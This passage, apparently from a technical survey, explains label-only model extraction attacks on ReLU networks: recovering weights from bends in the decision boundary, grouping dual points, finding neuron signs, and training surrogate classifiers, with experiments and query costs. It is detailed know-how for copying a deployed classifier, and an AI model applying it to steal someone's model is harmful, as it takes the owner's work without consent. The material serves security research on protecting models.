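With two inputs, the matrices T₁ and T₂ have no columns, so the rank is at most 1 and every pair passes. With three inputs there are three columns, which is enough for a pair to fail. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) gives an earlier version of the test that compares only the directions and leaves out u₁ − u₂. That version can reject a pair of bends in the first layer only if there are at least four inputs.

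Consider the three-input network f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₃) − 1. Four of its bends are:

| Bend | Neuron that switches | Point u | Direction of the dual space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x₁) | (0, ½, ½) | (0, 1, −1) |
| B | ReLU(x₁) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| C | ReLU(x₂) | (−1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| D | ReLU(x₂) | (½, 0, ½) | (1, 0, −1) |

For A and B, all three columns have 0 as their first entry, so the rank is 2 and the pair correctly passes. For B and C, the rank is 3 and the attacker correctly rejects the pair. But A and D also have rank 2, even though different neurons caused the two bends. Both bends lie at the edge of the same flat piece of the decision boundary, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, so the test finds that plane instead of an activation boundary.

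This false match can happen with any number of inputs. Ito and colleagues found many such matches in the deeper layers of trained networks, and detected them by checking whether the supposed activation boundary is parallel to a neighbouring piece of the decision boundary at nearly every bend in the group. The attacker rejects the false lines in the two-input example for the same reason.

Once the attacker has a correct group, they can compute the signature with linear algebra. The neuron's weight vector w is perpendicular to every direction within its activation boundary, so w · t = 0 for every column t. For A and B, the column (0, 0, 1) gives w₃ = 0, and (0, 1, −1) then gives w₂ = 0, so w is a multiple of (1, 0, 0). The neuron also adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum. The bias equals −w · u for any point u on the activation boundary, and in this example it is 0.

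Real measurements contain small errors, so the measured rank never falls below d. The attacker instead uses singular value decomposition, which measures how far the columns extend in each direction. If the columns barely extend in one direction, the pair passes, and that direction is the signature.

Carlini and colleagues found that numerical errors made about one in a million unrelated pairs of bends appear to match. At that rate, a million bends would produce around 500,000 false matches. The researchers therefore look for sets of bends that all match one another, and they also test bends in threes, which removed all the false matches they saw.

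### Repeating the process for deeper layers

The activation boundary of a neuron in a deeper layer usually bends when plotted against the original inputs. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 3 and is on when the result is positive. It switches along x₁ + x₂ = 3 where both inputs are positive, but along x₂ = 3 where x₁ is negative. The boundary is a single straight line, a₁ + a₂ = 3, when plotted against the first-layer outputs a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂).

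An attacker who has fully recovered the first layer can therefore recognise the bends caused by its neurons and set them aside, convert the remaining bends into first-layer outputs, and apply the same test and equations to those outputs to recover the second layer. They then repeat the process for each later layer, using the outputs of the layer before it.

The conversion loses some information, because a neuron that is off outputs 0. If a first-layer neuron is off at a bend, the weight connecting that neuron to the second layer can't be recovered from that bend. The rank test therefore compares the rank with the number of neurons in the previous layer that are on at one or both of the bends, rather than with d.

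The attacker also needs more than two bends per neuron. If each neuron in the previous layer were on half the time, independently of the others, the chance of missing a particular weight in m bends would be 1/2ᵐ. Eight bends would then leave one of 256 weights unmeasured on average. In this ideal case, the number of bends needed grows only with the logarithm of the layer's width, but it can be far larger when some neurons are rarely on.

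### Finding which side is on

The signature leaves two possible signs for each neuron, and the attacker needs the right one before starting on the next layer. Trying every combination for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by testing each neuron separately.

The attacker starts at one of the neuron's dual points, walks along the decision boundary in both directions, and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The neuron's output changes and affects later neurons on the side where it is on, but stays at 0 on the side where it is off. Later neurons therefore tend to change faster on the on side and switch after a shorter distance.

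A rough calculation shows how large the difference should be. Suppose a step changes the input of the target neuron by ε and those of the other d − 1 neurons in its layer by about ε/√d each. The changes in the other neurons have a combined size of about ε. On the side where the target neuron is on, its own change brings the total to √(ε² + ε²), or about 1.4ε. Later neurons should therefore change about 1.4 times as fast on that side as on the other. Carlini and colleagues measured an average ratio of about 1.2.

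One comparison can easily give the wrong answer, so the attacker repeats it at many dual points and takes a majority vote. If 65% of the comparisons favour one side, about 100 are enough for 99% confidence, but at 55% the attacker needs about 1,000. The attacker should count only bends caused by later layers, because the target neuron cannot affect bends from its own layer or earlier ones. They can recognise those bends because they already have the signatures of the neurons that cause them.

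The last hidden layer has no later neurons to switch, so the attacker instead measures how far the boundary between two classes continues before it meets the boundary of a third. This method can't be used in the two-input example because it has only two classes, but the direction of the boundary made the sign obvious in that case.

### The experiment on a network with 935,370 parameters

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to sort CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, into ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth of 64, and ten outputs, for a total of 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the signatures, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, and got all 832 signs right. Finding the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with GPU support, and the signs took about 8.5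 hours.

The task was easier than the parameter count suggests, because 84% of the parameters belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. A few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but the later ones could need millions because some neurons were rarely active. The signs were also easier to find in the first layer, where about ten comparisons per neuron were enough. After the first run, the signs of thirteen neurons in the second and third layers were still uncertain, and the researchers had to test those neurons again with new points.

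This was a proof of concept that relied on white-box access, so it did not show that someone could copy the network through an ordinary prediction service. The researchers calculated the directions of the boundary pieces from the network's weights instead of searching for them with queries. When they attacked a layer, they assumed they had recovered all the earlier layers perfectly. To recover the signs, they supplied the dual points and the directions of the neighbouring pieces in advance.

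They also left out the time needed to group the bends. They checked that the grouping test worked, but comparing a million bends in pairs would have taken weeks. Chen and colleagues have since proposed a faster grouping method, and Ito and colleagues have carried out the whole attack using only labels on much smaller trained networks.

The experiment is arguably a better guide to what someone could do with a published boundary than to what they could do with queries. An exact description of the boundary would give an attacker the dual points and the directions of the pieces, which the researchers got from white-box access. It would not show which neuron caused each bend, so the attacker would still have to do the grouping. The attacker would not need every piece, only a sample with enough bends from every neuron.

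The network also classified only 52% of test images correctly, which is normal for a fully connected ReLU network on this task. Carlini and colleagues cite a network of a different design that gets 99.5% right, but their attack doesn't apply to that design.

### What the attack assumes

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Every layer must be fully connected, so that each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and every hidden neuron must be a ReLU.

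They also assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs. In the sign experiment, they drew inputs at random between −5 and 5, although the pixel values in the training images ran from 0 to 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would reject most of these inputs. It would also limit the precision of the searches, because a pixel with 256 possible values can't change by a millionth of its range.

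The network must also compute its answers with high precision, since small errors in locating the boundary become larger errors in the weights. In their 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues tightened the precision of their boundary searches from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ for a network with four hidden neurons. The largest error in any parameter fell from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 220,000, while the number of queries rose by only 14%. Carlini and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic in their experiment.

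If the exact boundary were published, an attacker could measure its bends directly, without needing to query the model on arbitrary inputs and get precise answers. A low-resolution chart would blur the bends too much to measure, so the attacker would still need those queries.

### What the boundary leaves undetermined

Even a perfect attack can't recover the exact numbers in the owner's file, because reordering a layer's neurons or rescaling their weights by positive multipliers doesn't change the network's answers. The CIFAR-10 network has 832 of these multipliers, one for each hidden neuron. A negative multiplier would swap the neuron's on and off sides and change the answers, so the attacker has to find each neuron's sign. This isn't necessary for neurons that use tanh, because flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of one leaves the answers unchanged.

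Similarly, an attacker can recover only the differences between the logits, up to a common multiplier. For example, the owner of the CIFAR-10 network could add the same 64 numbers to the weights of each of the ten outputs, and the same constant to each bias, without moving the boundary.

Finally, the boundary contains no information about neurons that never affect the label. Suppose we add ReLU(x₁ − 10) to the two-input network. The new neuron is active only where x₁ is above 10, and the classifier already accepts every input there. The neuron changes the value of f in that region but doesn't move the boundary, so no attacker could discover it from labels. A copy without it would still give every input the same label.

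Neurons that are on for almost every input are more of a problem for the attacker. As Ito and colleagues point out, such a neuron causes few or no bends in the boundary, so an attacker may not find it, but it can't be left out because it affects the labels.

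## What recovery from labels alone has cost on trained networks

Carlini and colleagues claim that the number of queries grows only polynomially, but this depends on finding enough dual points for every neuron. Ito and colleagues argued at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026 that the claim fails for deep trained networks, because some neurons switch so rarely that the number of queries needed to observe them switching grows exponentially with depth.

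### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito and colleagues call a neuron persistent if it is off for at most a tiny share ε of inputs, and dead if it is on for at most that share. The share depends on which inputs the attacker tries. The researchers used Gaussian inputs, with each pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution. An attacker limited to N queries will probably never see a neuron switch if its ε is well below 1/N.

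The researchers trained five networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Each network had 20 layers, with 256 neurons per hidden layer. Average test accuracy was 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. In each layer, the researchers found the neuron that was on for the smallest share of inputs and the neuron that was off for the smallest share, and recorded those two shares. Both fell exponentially with depth.

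They then collected a million dual points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. The count was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. The attack starts each search from two random inputs, and 2p(1 − p) is the chance that they put the neuron in different states. That chance is 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is off once in a million inputs, so the attacker has to collect about 250,000 times as many dual points to get one from the second neuron.

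Carlini and colleagues described such neurons as rare, but their network had only four hidden layers. Few developers would use 20 fully connected layers to read digits, since much shallower networks usually get more than 94.7% right. The problem is therefore more serious for deep networks than for the small ones researchers have fully extracted so far.

### How one missing neuron affects the next layer

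An attacker who never sees a dead neuron switch on can safely leave it out of the copy, because its output is zero. But leaving out a persistent neuron spoils the recovery of the next layer, which depends on that neuron's output.

If all inputs are between −5 and 5, a first-layer neuron that computes a = ReLU(x₁ + 100) is always on, so a = x₁ + 100. Another first-layer neuron computes b = ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 103), which switches where x₁ + b = 3. The second-layer neuron therefore switches at b = 3 when x₁ is 0 and at b = 1 when x₁ is 2. An attacker who has found only b assumes that it switches at one fixed value of b, so no single weight and bias fit the measurements.

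In a layer with many neurons, the attacker can still recover weights, but they are slightly wrong. Ito and colleagues measured this error by leaving out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and trying to recover neurons in the tenth. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, where each neuron contributes less of the next layer's input. If θ is the angle between the recovered and true weight vectors, 1 − cos θ fell roughly in proportion to 1/d on MNIST and 1/d^1.5 on Fashion-MNIST as the width d rose from 16 to 256. This doesn't help an attacker much, because the network's owner chooses the width.

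The experiment gave the older attack an advantage by assuming that the attacker could still group the dual points correctly, even though a missing persistent neuron can also break the grouping test.

### Recovering persistent neurons from the layer after them

Ito and colleagues' solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a neuron that never switches off is a linear function of the previous layer. In the example, the second-layer neuron switches where x₁ + b = 3, so its activation boundary is flat again if the attacker plots it against both b and the original inputs. The attacker can measure this boundary and read off a coefficient of 1 for x₁. This coefficient is the product of the persistent neuron's weight and the weight that connects it to the second layer.

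The copy then contains a unit that passes on x₁ without a ReLU. The attacker doesn't need the persistent neuron's sign, because the neuron has no "off" side to identify. They don't need its bias of 100 either, because it adds to the −103 in the next layer to give −3.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, an attacker can recover only a weighted sum of their weight vectors from each neuron in the next layer. An attacker who measures as many independent sums as there are persistent neurons can use those sums as the weights of replacement units. These units carry the same information as the originals, and the attacker adjusts the next layer's weights to match.

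The grouping test also has to change. In the example, b equals x₂ wherever x₂ is positive, so any two dual points from that region fit the equation b − x₂ = 0, even if different neurons caused them. The new test requires an equation that holds only along the activation boundary, not for every small movement of the input. It usually needs more than two dual points. On MNIST networks, three were enough to tell correct groups from incorrect ones at widths of 128 and 256, and four at a width of 64.

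The researchers tried the method on networks whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, at widths of 64, 128 and 256. They found the correct number each time from dual points in the fifth layer. The space spanned by the recovered weights differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

The copy can give a wrong answer if a neuron it treats as fixed switches. With n persistent and m dead neurons, each switching on at most a share ε of inputs, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. For 20 such neurons and an ε of one in a billion, it could be wrong on at most 2 in 100 million random inputs. Cross-layer extraction avoids the exponential number of queries by giving up exact equivalence on very rare inputs. Most attackers would accept that. Ito and colleagues stress, however, that their analysis assumes dual points are measured without error.

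### A faster way to group dual points

Carlini and colleagues left the slow grouping step out of their largest experiment. Their test compares dual points in pairs, so doubling the number of points quadruples the number of comparisons. Each comparison requires computing the rank of about 2d vectors of length d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The time this takes grows with d³.

Zirui Chen and colleagues published a much faster test in August 2026. (Yi Chen led the 2024 attack on very small networks.) The test uses the normals, or perpendicular directions, of the two flat pieces that meet at a dual point. The attacker has already measured these normals while looking for dual points, so the test needs no new queries.

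Consider a network with four inputs, f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄) − 1. Three of its bends are:

| Bend | Neuron that switches | Normal on its "on" side | Normal on its "off" side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x₁) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | ReLU(x₁) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| C | ReLU(x₂) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

In each row, the difference between the two normals is the neuron's weight vector, which is (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and B and (0, 1, 0, 0) for C. Labels reveal only the direction of each normal, not its length, so an attacker can't subtract one from the other to get the weight vector. But the weight vector must lie in the plane that contains both normals. If two bends come from the same neuron, both planes contain its weight vector, so the four normals have a rank of at most 3. The normals for A and B have rank 3 and pass this test, while those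 for B and C have rank 4 and fail. The attacker now needs the rank of only four vectors instead of about 2d.

Although different neurons caused A and C, they also have rank 3 because they lie on the same flat piece and share the normal (0, 1, 1, 0). Chen and colleagues' second test avoids this false match. For each bend, it estimates the weight vector as the part of one normal that is perpendicular to the other. This gives clearly different directions for A and C, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The attacker doesn't yet know which side of each bend is "on", so they calculate the estimate both ways and use the closest match.

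The estimates are exact in this example because the neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular. For random weight vectors of equal length, Chen and colleagues proved that the average error, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle, is at most 1/d. The second test therefore works best in wide networks, and the rank test is more reliable in narrow ones.

They also reduced the number of comparisons by picking one dual point, comparing it with all the others, setting aside those that match, and repeating with what remains.

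For 2,000 dual points from the first layer of a network with the same design as Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the second test took about a minute and the rank test about four and a half minutes. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that the older method would take 847 hours. They ran it on only 200 points, which took 11.8 hours, compared with less than a second for the second test. The older method is also slowest on the first layer, because each vector there has 3,072 entries.

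The new tests missed some matches in deeper layers. In this network's fourth layer, the rank test found 88.6% of the pairs that belonged together, but every match it reported was correct. An attacker can make up for missed matches by collecting more dual points.

Chen and colleagues also recovered signatures from labels alone in an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons:

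| Layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 64 | 21 million | 3 minutes |
| Second | All 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |

They estimate that the older grouping method would have needed about two months for the second layer. But when they attacked each layer, they supplied the true weights of the earlier layers, because the older method of finding signs made mistakes in deep layers. The results show that grouping no longer delays the attack, but they don't demonstrate a complete extraction.

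### Convolutional layers

The same group extended the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used to recognise images. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, and many units apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, to different patches. A max-pooling step then keeps only the largest output from each small block of units.

With max-pooling, the decision boundary can bend where two units in a block tie for the largest output, as well as where a unit switches on or off. Few bends come from the same unit or the same pair, so attackers who grouped them by unit would waste most of them. Chen and colleagues instead combine bends from different units, because all the bends depend on the same kernel.

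To do this, the attacker must know which patch each bend involves. The attacker can identify the patch from the estimated weight vector, whose entries are zero for every pixel outside it. For a tie between two units, the nonzero entries cover both patches.

Chen and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a 1998 digit-recognition network, in 12.65 hours with 2.1 billion queries. No weight was off by more than about 10⁻¹¹. They used their own recovered first layer to attack the second, so this part of the extraction needed no inside information. The two layers contain only about 2,600 weights and biases, and the attack did not recover the network's fully connected layers.

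An earlier attack by the group on LeNet-5 used the network's logits and needed about 160 million queries. The label-only attack needed about 13 times as many, a smaller increase than the factor of 20 to 100 that Tramèr and colleagues found for linear models. The two LeNet-5 attacks use different methods, so the factor of 13 is only a rough estimate of the effect of hiding the logits.

### Finding the signs without walking along the boundary

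Carlini and colleagues found each neuron's sign by walking along the decision boundary from its dual points. The walks take many queries, and in deep layers each comparison of the two directions is only slightly more accurate than a guess.

In September 2026, two groups published methods that compare the normals at a dual point instead. For example, the signature of the neuron at bend A in the table above is a multiple of (1, 0, 0, 0). The cosine of the angle between this direction and the normal is 0.58 on the "on" side and 0 on the "off" side. The normal on the "on" side is closer to the signature because it includes the neuron's own weight vector.

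A single comparison can give the wrong answer, because other neurons' weights may point in a similar direction and cancel out the neuron's own contribution. Ito and colleagues therefore compute the squared cosine on each side, subtract one from the other, and average the result over many dual points. They first correct for earlier layers stretching some directions more than others. They also reduce the influence of directions in which many neurons' weights cluster, as often happens in trained networks.

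For a layer of width d with about half its neurons on, they estimate that the cosine has a variance of about 2/d on the "off" side and 6/d on the "on" side. The squared cosine on the "on" side minus the squared cosine on the "off" side then has a mean of 4/d and a standard deviation of about 8.9/d. Averaging over N dual points divides the standard deviation by √N, so the attacker needs about 45 dual points for the mean to be three standard errors above zero.

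This estimate fits the experiment well. With 50 dual points per neuron, Ito and colleagues' method got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers of an MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer, and a further algebraic check corrected the other four. With the same dual points, the walking method got only 337 right, and its accuracy fell from 82% in the second layer to 53% in the fifth, close to guessing. Fifty points are too few for the walking method, which normally uses 100 to 1,000. However, it also needs new queries for every walk, while Ito and colleagues' method needs none because it reuses the dual points from signature recovery.

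*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the normal on the "on" side tends to be longer, because it includes an extra contribution. An attacker can't measure the normals' lengths from labels, but can measure how close each normal is to parallel with the neuron's weight vector. Because the two normals differ only by a multiple of that vector, the longer one must be closer to parallel with it. Both methods therefore look for the side whose normal is better aligned with the signature.

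Tang and colleagues also calculated how often one comparison should be right. Let a be the part of the neuron's weight vector that the attacker can influence through the earlier layers, and let τ be the sum of the squared inner products between a and the corresponding vectors of the other neurons that are on. If the later layers' contributions behave like independent random numbers, the probability is

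1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin(‖a‖² / √(‖a‖⁴ + 4τ))

If a is at right angles to all the other vectors, τ is 0 and the comparison is always right. If a has length 1 and τ is 0.75, the comparison is right two-thirds of the time. The more the neurons' weights overlap, the closer the probability of a correct comparison gets to one half.

On an MNIST network, the new method got 68.7% of comparisons right, against 60.9% for the walking method. The number of comparisons an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin over 50%, so the new method needs about a third as many.

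Majority voting still left some signs wrong, so Tang and colleagues combined it with a system of equations. While the attacker stays on one flat piece of the boundary, the two highest logits remain equal. Each movement along the piece therefore gives a linear equation for how much each neuron contributes to the difference between those logits, and a neuron that contributes nothing is off. In deep layers the equations usually have too many unknowns to solve, so the researchers first removed the neurons that the votes identified as off with high confidence.

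| | CIFAR-10 network, 8 hidden layers | MNIST network, 4 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signs, alignment with equations | 512 of 512 | 320 of 320 |
| Correct signs, walking with equations | 469 of 512 | 296 of 320 |
| Queries, alignment with equations | 2.3 billion (estimated) | 440 million |
| Queries, walking with equations | 48 billion (estimated) | 1.8 billion |

The walking method had 1,000 dual points per neuron in this comparison, and the alignment method had 200. The walking method's mistakes take a lot of computation to fix because the attacker doesn't know which signs are wrong. Tang and colleagues calculate that trying every combination of the doubtful signs in the worst layer would take up to 2⁵² attempts for the CIFAR-10 network and 2⁸² for the MNIST network.

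The two groups tested different networks, so their results don't show which method is more accurate. Both groups also gave their methods the correct signatures and earlier layers in these tests. The evidence for Ito and colleagues' method is stronger in one respect, because they later used it in a complete attack with measured, imperfect values.

### A complete attack on trained networks

Carlini and colleagues had already added a complete label-only attack to an updated version of their paper, but its target was an untrained, artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They chose weight vectors at right angles to one another and set the biases so that each neuron was on about half the time. Ito and colleagues point out that this makes the signs much easier to find.

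Ito and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on deep ReLU networks trained on real data. Their four targets each had 784 inputs, ten classes, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and about 14,000 parameters.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Dual points | Queries | Time to find signatures | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 25 seconds | 98.477% |
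| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 66 minutes | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 2.5 minutes | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 47 minutes | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every hidden neuron in the two shallower networks. It missed three in the deeper MNIST network and one in the deeper Fashion-MNIST network. Each missed neuron was active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. The researchers found no persistent neurons in the four networks. When scaled to length 1, each recovered weight vector was less than 0.00001 from the true one.

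Collecting dual points took almost all the queries, at about 265,000 per point. All the later steps together added less than 0.2%. The deeper networks needed 20 times as many queries because the researchers collected 20 times as many dual points.

At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries would cost about $530,000 for a network with four hidden layers and $10.6 million for one with six, compared with $6.50 for the label-only copy of a linear digit classifier. At 1,000 queries a second, a service would take two months to answer the queries for the shallower network and more than three years for the deeper one, which would give its owner plenty of time to notice the attack.

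#### Problems in the deeper layers

Some weights were hard to measure. To find the weight that connects neuron P to neuron Q in the next layer, the attacker needs a dual point of Q at which P is on, and such points are rare if P is usually off where Q switches. Ito and colleagues search for them by starting from a known dual point of Q and moving along Q's activation boundary towards the region where P is on. If P is never on where Q switches, they use cross-layer extraction instead.

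The grouping test also accepted some bends from the wrong layer. Two dual points that belong to a neuron in the next layer can look as if they belong to one in the current layer if the same current-layer neurons are on at both points. To check a suspected neuron, the researchers predict another place where its activation boundary should cross the decision boundary, and test whether the decision boundary bends there. It should bend if the neuron is real, and usually doesn't otherwise.

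Errors in the recovered weights can lead to wrong signs. Ito and colleagues decide the most certain signs first and use them to help find the rest. Each measured normal should be a combination of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on where it was measured. They then count the normals that break this rule, reverse whichever sign lowers the count most, and repeat until no single reversal lowers it.

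#### What the agreement figures measure

Ito and colleagues compared the labels given by the copied and original networks on 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise. The copy of the MNIST network with four hidden layers disagreed with the original 1,523 times, and the copy of the corresponding Fashion-MNIST network never did. Numerical error probably caused the disagreements, because the attack had recovered all the hidden neurons in that MNIST network, which rules out missing neurons.

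These figures don't measure how often a copy agrees with the original on real pictures of digits or clothes. In an MNIST picture, unlike in noise, most pixels are black and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A neuron that is almost always off for noise could be on for many pictures of a particular digit, and a copy without it might get those pictures wrong. A network may also give most noise the same label, and then even a poor copy would often agree with it.

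However, the recovered weights were so close to the originals that the copies probably agree with the original networks on most real images too. Running the copies on the standard MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets would settle this and give a better idea of how well a copy would work in practice.

### Other kinds of network

Like Carlini and colleagues' attack, all these label-only attacks work only on networks with ReLU units. Chen and colleagues cite other label-only attacks on convolutional networks that use average pooling, which takes the mean of each block instead of the maximum. One of these attacks took 191 hours and 5.4 billion queries to recover the second convolutional layer of a version of LeNet-5 with average pooling.

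They also cite attacks on networks with other activation functions, including PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative values by a learned number instead of setting them to zero. They list these attacks separately from the label-only attacks, which they say focus on ReLU networks.

None of the experiments described here involved a transformer, the design behind current large language models. Transformers combine information from different parts of the input using the softmax function, which is curved, so their decision boundaries are not made of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends. An attacker could not measure these boundaries in the same way.

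## Copying a classifier's behaviour without its weights

An attacker who can't recover a classifier's weights can still train another model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers. The copy is not exact, but the method works on any classifier that answers queries, including a transformer, because the attacker doesn't have to measure bends in the boundary. It also needs far fewer queries than recovering the weights. Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion queries to recover a network with about 14,000 parameters. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used 45,000 hard labels to train a surrogate that agreed with a network of about 21 million parameters on 96.8% of test pictures.

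### Training a surrogate

The attacker first needs inputs to send to the classifier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) divides attacks into data-based ones, which start from real inputs, and data-free ones, which generate their own. Someone copying a spam filter could use 10,000 emails from their own inbox. They send each email to the filter, record the label it returns, and set aside 1,000 of the labelled emails for testing.

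The attacker then trains a surrogate model on the other 9,000 emails. Training makes many small adjustments to the surrogate's weights to reduce the total loss over these emails. The loss measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the target's. With hard labels, the usual loss for one email is −ln p, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the target's label. If the target labels an email as spam and the surrogate gives spam a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If an adjustment raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can train the surrogate to match those instead.

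Next, the attacker measures fidelity on the 1,000 emails they set aside. If the two models agree on 950 of them, fidelity is about 95%, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. To measure accuracy, the attacker also needs the correct labels, which they could get by reading the emails.

These measurements can mislead an attacker whose test inputs don't resemble real ones. One of Oliynyk and colleagues' surrogates, trained on computer-generated pictures, agreed with the target on 97.5% of held-out generated pictures but only 74.0% of real pictures.

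The attacker can then choose more inputs and repeat the process, as in the adaptive retraining of linear models. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) mentions choosing them by the surrogate's uncertainty or by disagreement, which usually means that several trial surrogates give different answers. In *INVERSENET*, Gong, Chen and colleagues began by repeatedly choosing the pictures least similar to any they had already chosen, so that a few queries covered a large collection. The attacker can calculate both uncertainty and similarity on their own computer, without the target's scores.

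Choosing inputs by uncertainty works better once the surrogate is reasonably good. It raised the fidelity of Oliynyk and colleagues' surrogates by 3 to 5 percentage points with 10,000 generated images, but sometimes lowered fidelity with 1,000 or 5,000.

The loss uses only the inputs and the target's answers, so the surrogate can have any design flexible enough to produce a similar boundary. For example, a decision tree can imitate a sloping boundary with many small steps, but a linear model can't imitate a boundary that bends. Gong and colleagues attacked a commercial Alibaba Cloud service that detects pornographic pictures. Its documentation didn't describe the model's design, so they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, as the surrogate.

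Khouna and colleagues found that attackers made better copies of decision trees and random forests when they used a surrogate model of the same type as the target. Knowing the target's training settings gave them no further advantage.

### Why surrogates rarely match the target exactly

An attacker knows what the surrogate should answer only for the inputs they queried. Suppose a classifier accepts any applicant with a score above 0.5, and an attacker has seen it reject 0.4 and accept 0.6. Surrogates with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 both fit these answers, but give different answers for every score between those thresholds.

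Chance partly determines which surrogate the attacker gets. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. A graphics processor may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Over thousands of training steps, even these tiny errors can grow enough to change some of the surrogate's answers.

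Jagielski and colleagues tested how much this matters in the clothing-picture experiment that produced the 93.4% and 60.2% agreement figures. They ran each arrangement ten times. In some arrangements, the surrogates shared the target's starting weights, its order of examples, or both.

| Test inputs | Same starting weights and order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
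|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Pictures altered to fool the target | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixel values | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Two networks trained with the same random settings still disagreed on 6.3% of ordinary pictures, and only the hardware could have caused the differences. An attacker would therefore gain very little on such pictures from learning the owner's random settings. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even someone with the owner's exact training data could not get above about 93.4% fidelity.

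That figure applies to one dataset and one training procedure. In another experiment in the same paper, surrogates reached 97.6% fidelity on photographs of house numbers. Jagielski and colleagues also cite a more general result about deep networks with random weights. To copy such a network, training methods that use only averages over many examples, such as gradient descent, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Methods that recover weights from individual bends avoid this problem because they don't rely on averages.

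Oliynyk and colleagues found that most of the difficulty in copying a target classifier comes from its mistakes. Their best surrogate matched the target's answer on 98.2% of the pictures the target got right, but on only 51.4% of those the target got wrong. This may be because a correct answer usually follows a pattern that many other pictures share, while a mistake is more likely to depend on the details of the target's training. A more accurate target is easier to copy because it makes fewer mistakes.

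One paper describes the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but the limit isn't strict. One of the paper's own surrogates agreed with its target on 91.95% of pictures, although the target classified only 91.76% correctly.

Surrogates with similar fidelity can also give different answers for the same person. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied networks that predict people's income, employment and whether they have moved house. They made 5,000 variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a small share of its units, and repeated this for ten shares from 1% to 10%. With at most 3% of units off, some variants of the income surrogate gave a different answer from the reference model for 8% to 10% of people.

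Baltz and colleagues also report that between 20% and 100% of people got conflicting predictions from at least one variant. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure can be high even when each variant rarely disagrees with the reference model. If each of 5,000 variants disagreed with the reference model about a different 0.02% of people, every person would get a conflicting prediction from one of them. On the house-moving task, the measure reached 100% even though no variant with few units off differed much from the reference model.

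Publishing the boundary would show an attacker how the classifier labels the inputs between those they had queried. In the example of the applicants, the attacker would know that the threshold was exactly 0.5. With a deep network, they could train the surrogate on many more labelled inputs. This would probably bring it closer to the target, but training alone would not guarantee an exact match.

### Placing the queries along the boundary

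An attacker who has no real data must decide which artificial inputs to send. *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* (Biton Dor and Mirsky, 2024) describes an attack that uses inputs near the boundary, where the target classifier is least confident.

For small images, their attack starts with 20,000 images of random noise. The attacker sends them all to the target, reads the probabilities, and keeps the 6,000 images whose most likely class has the lowest probability. The attacker then adds a little random noise to these to make a new batch of 20,000. After 30 or 40 rounds, the attacker trains a surrogate on the images from every round.

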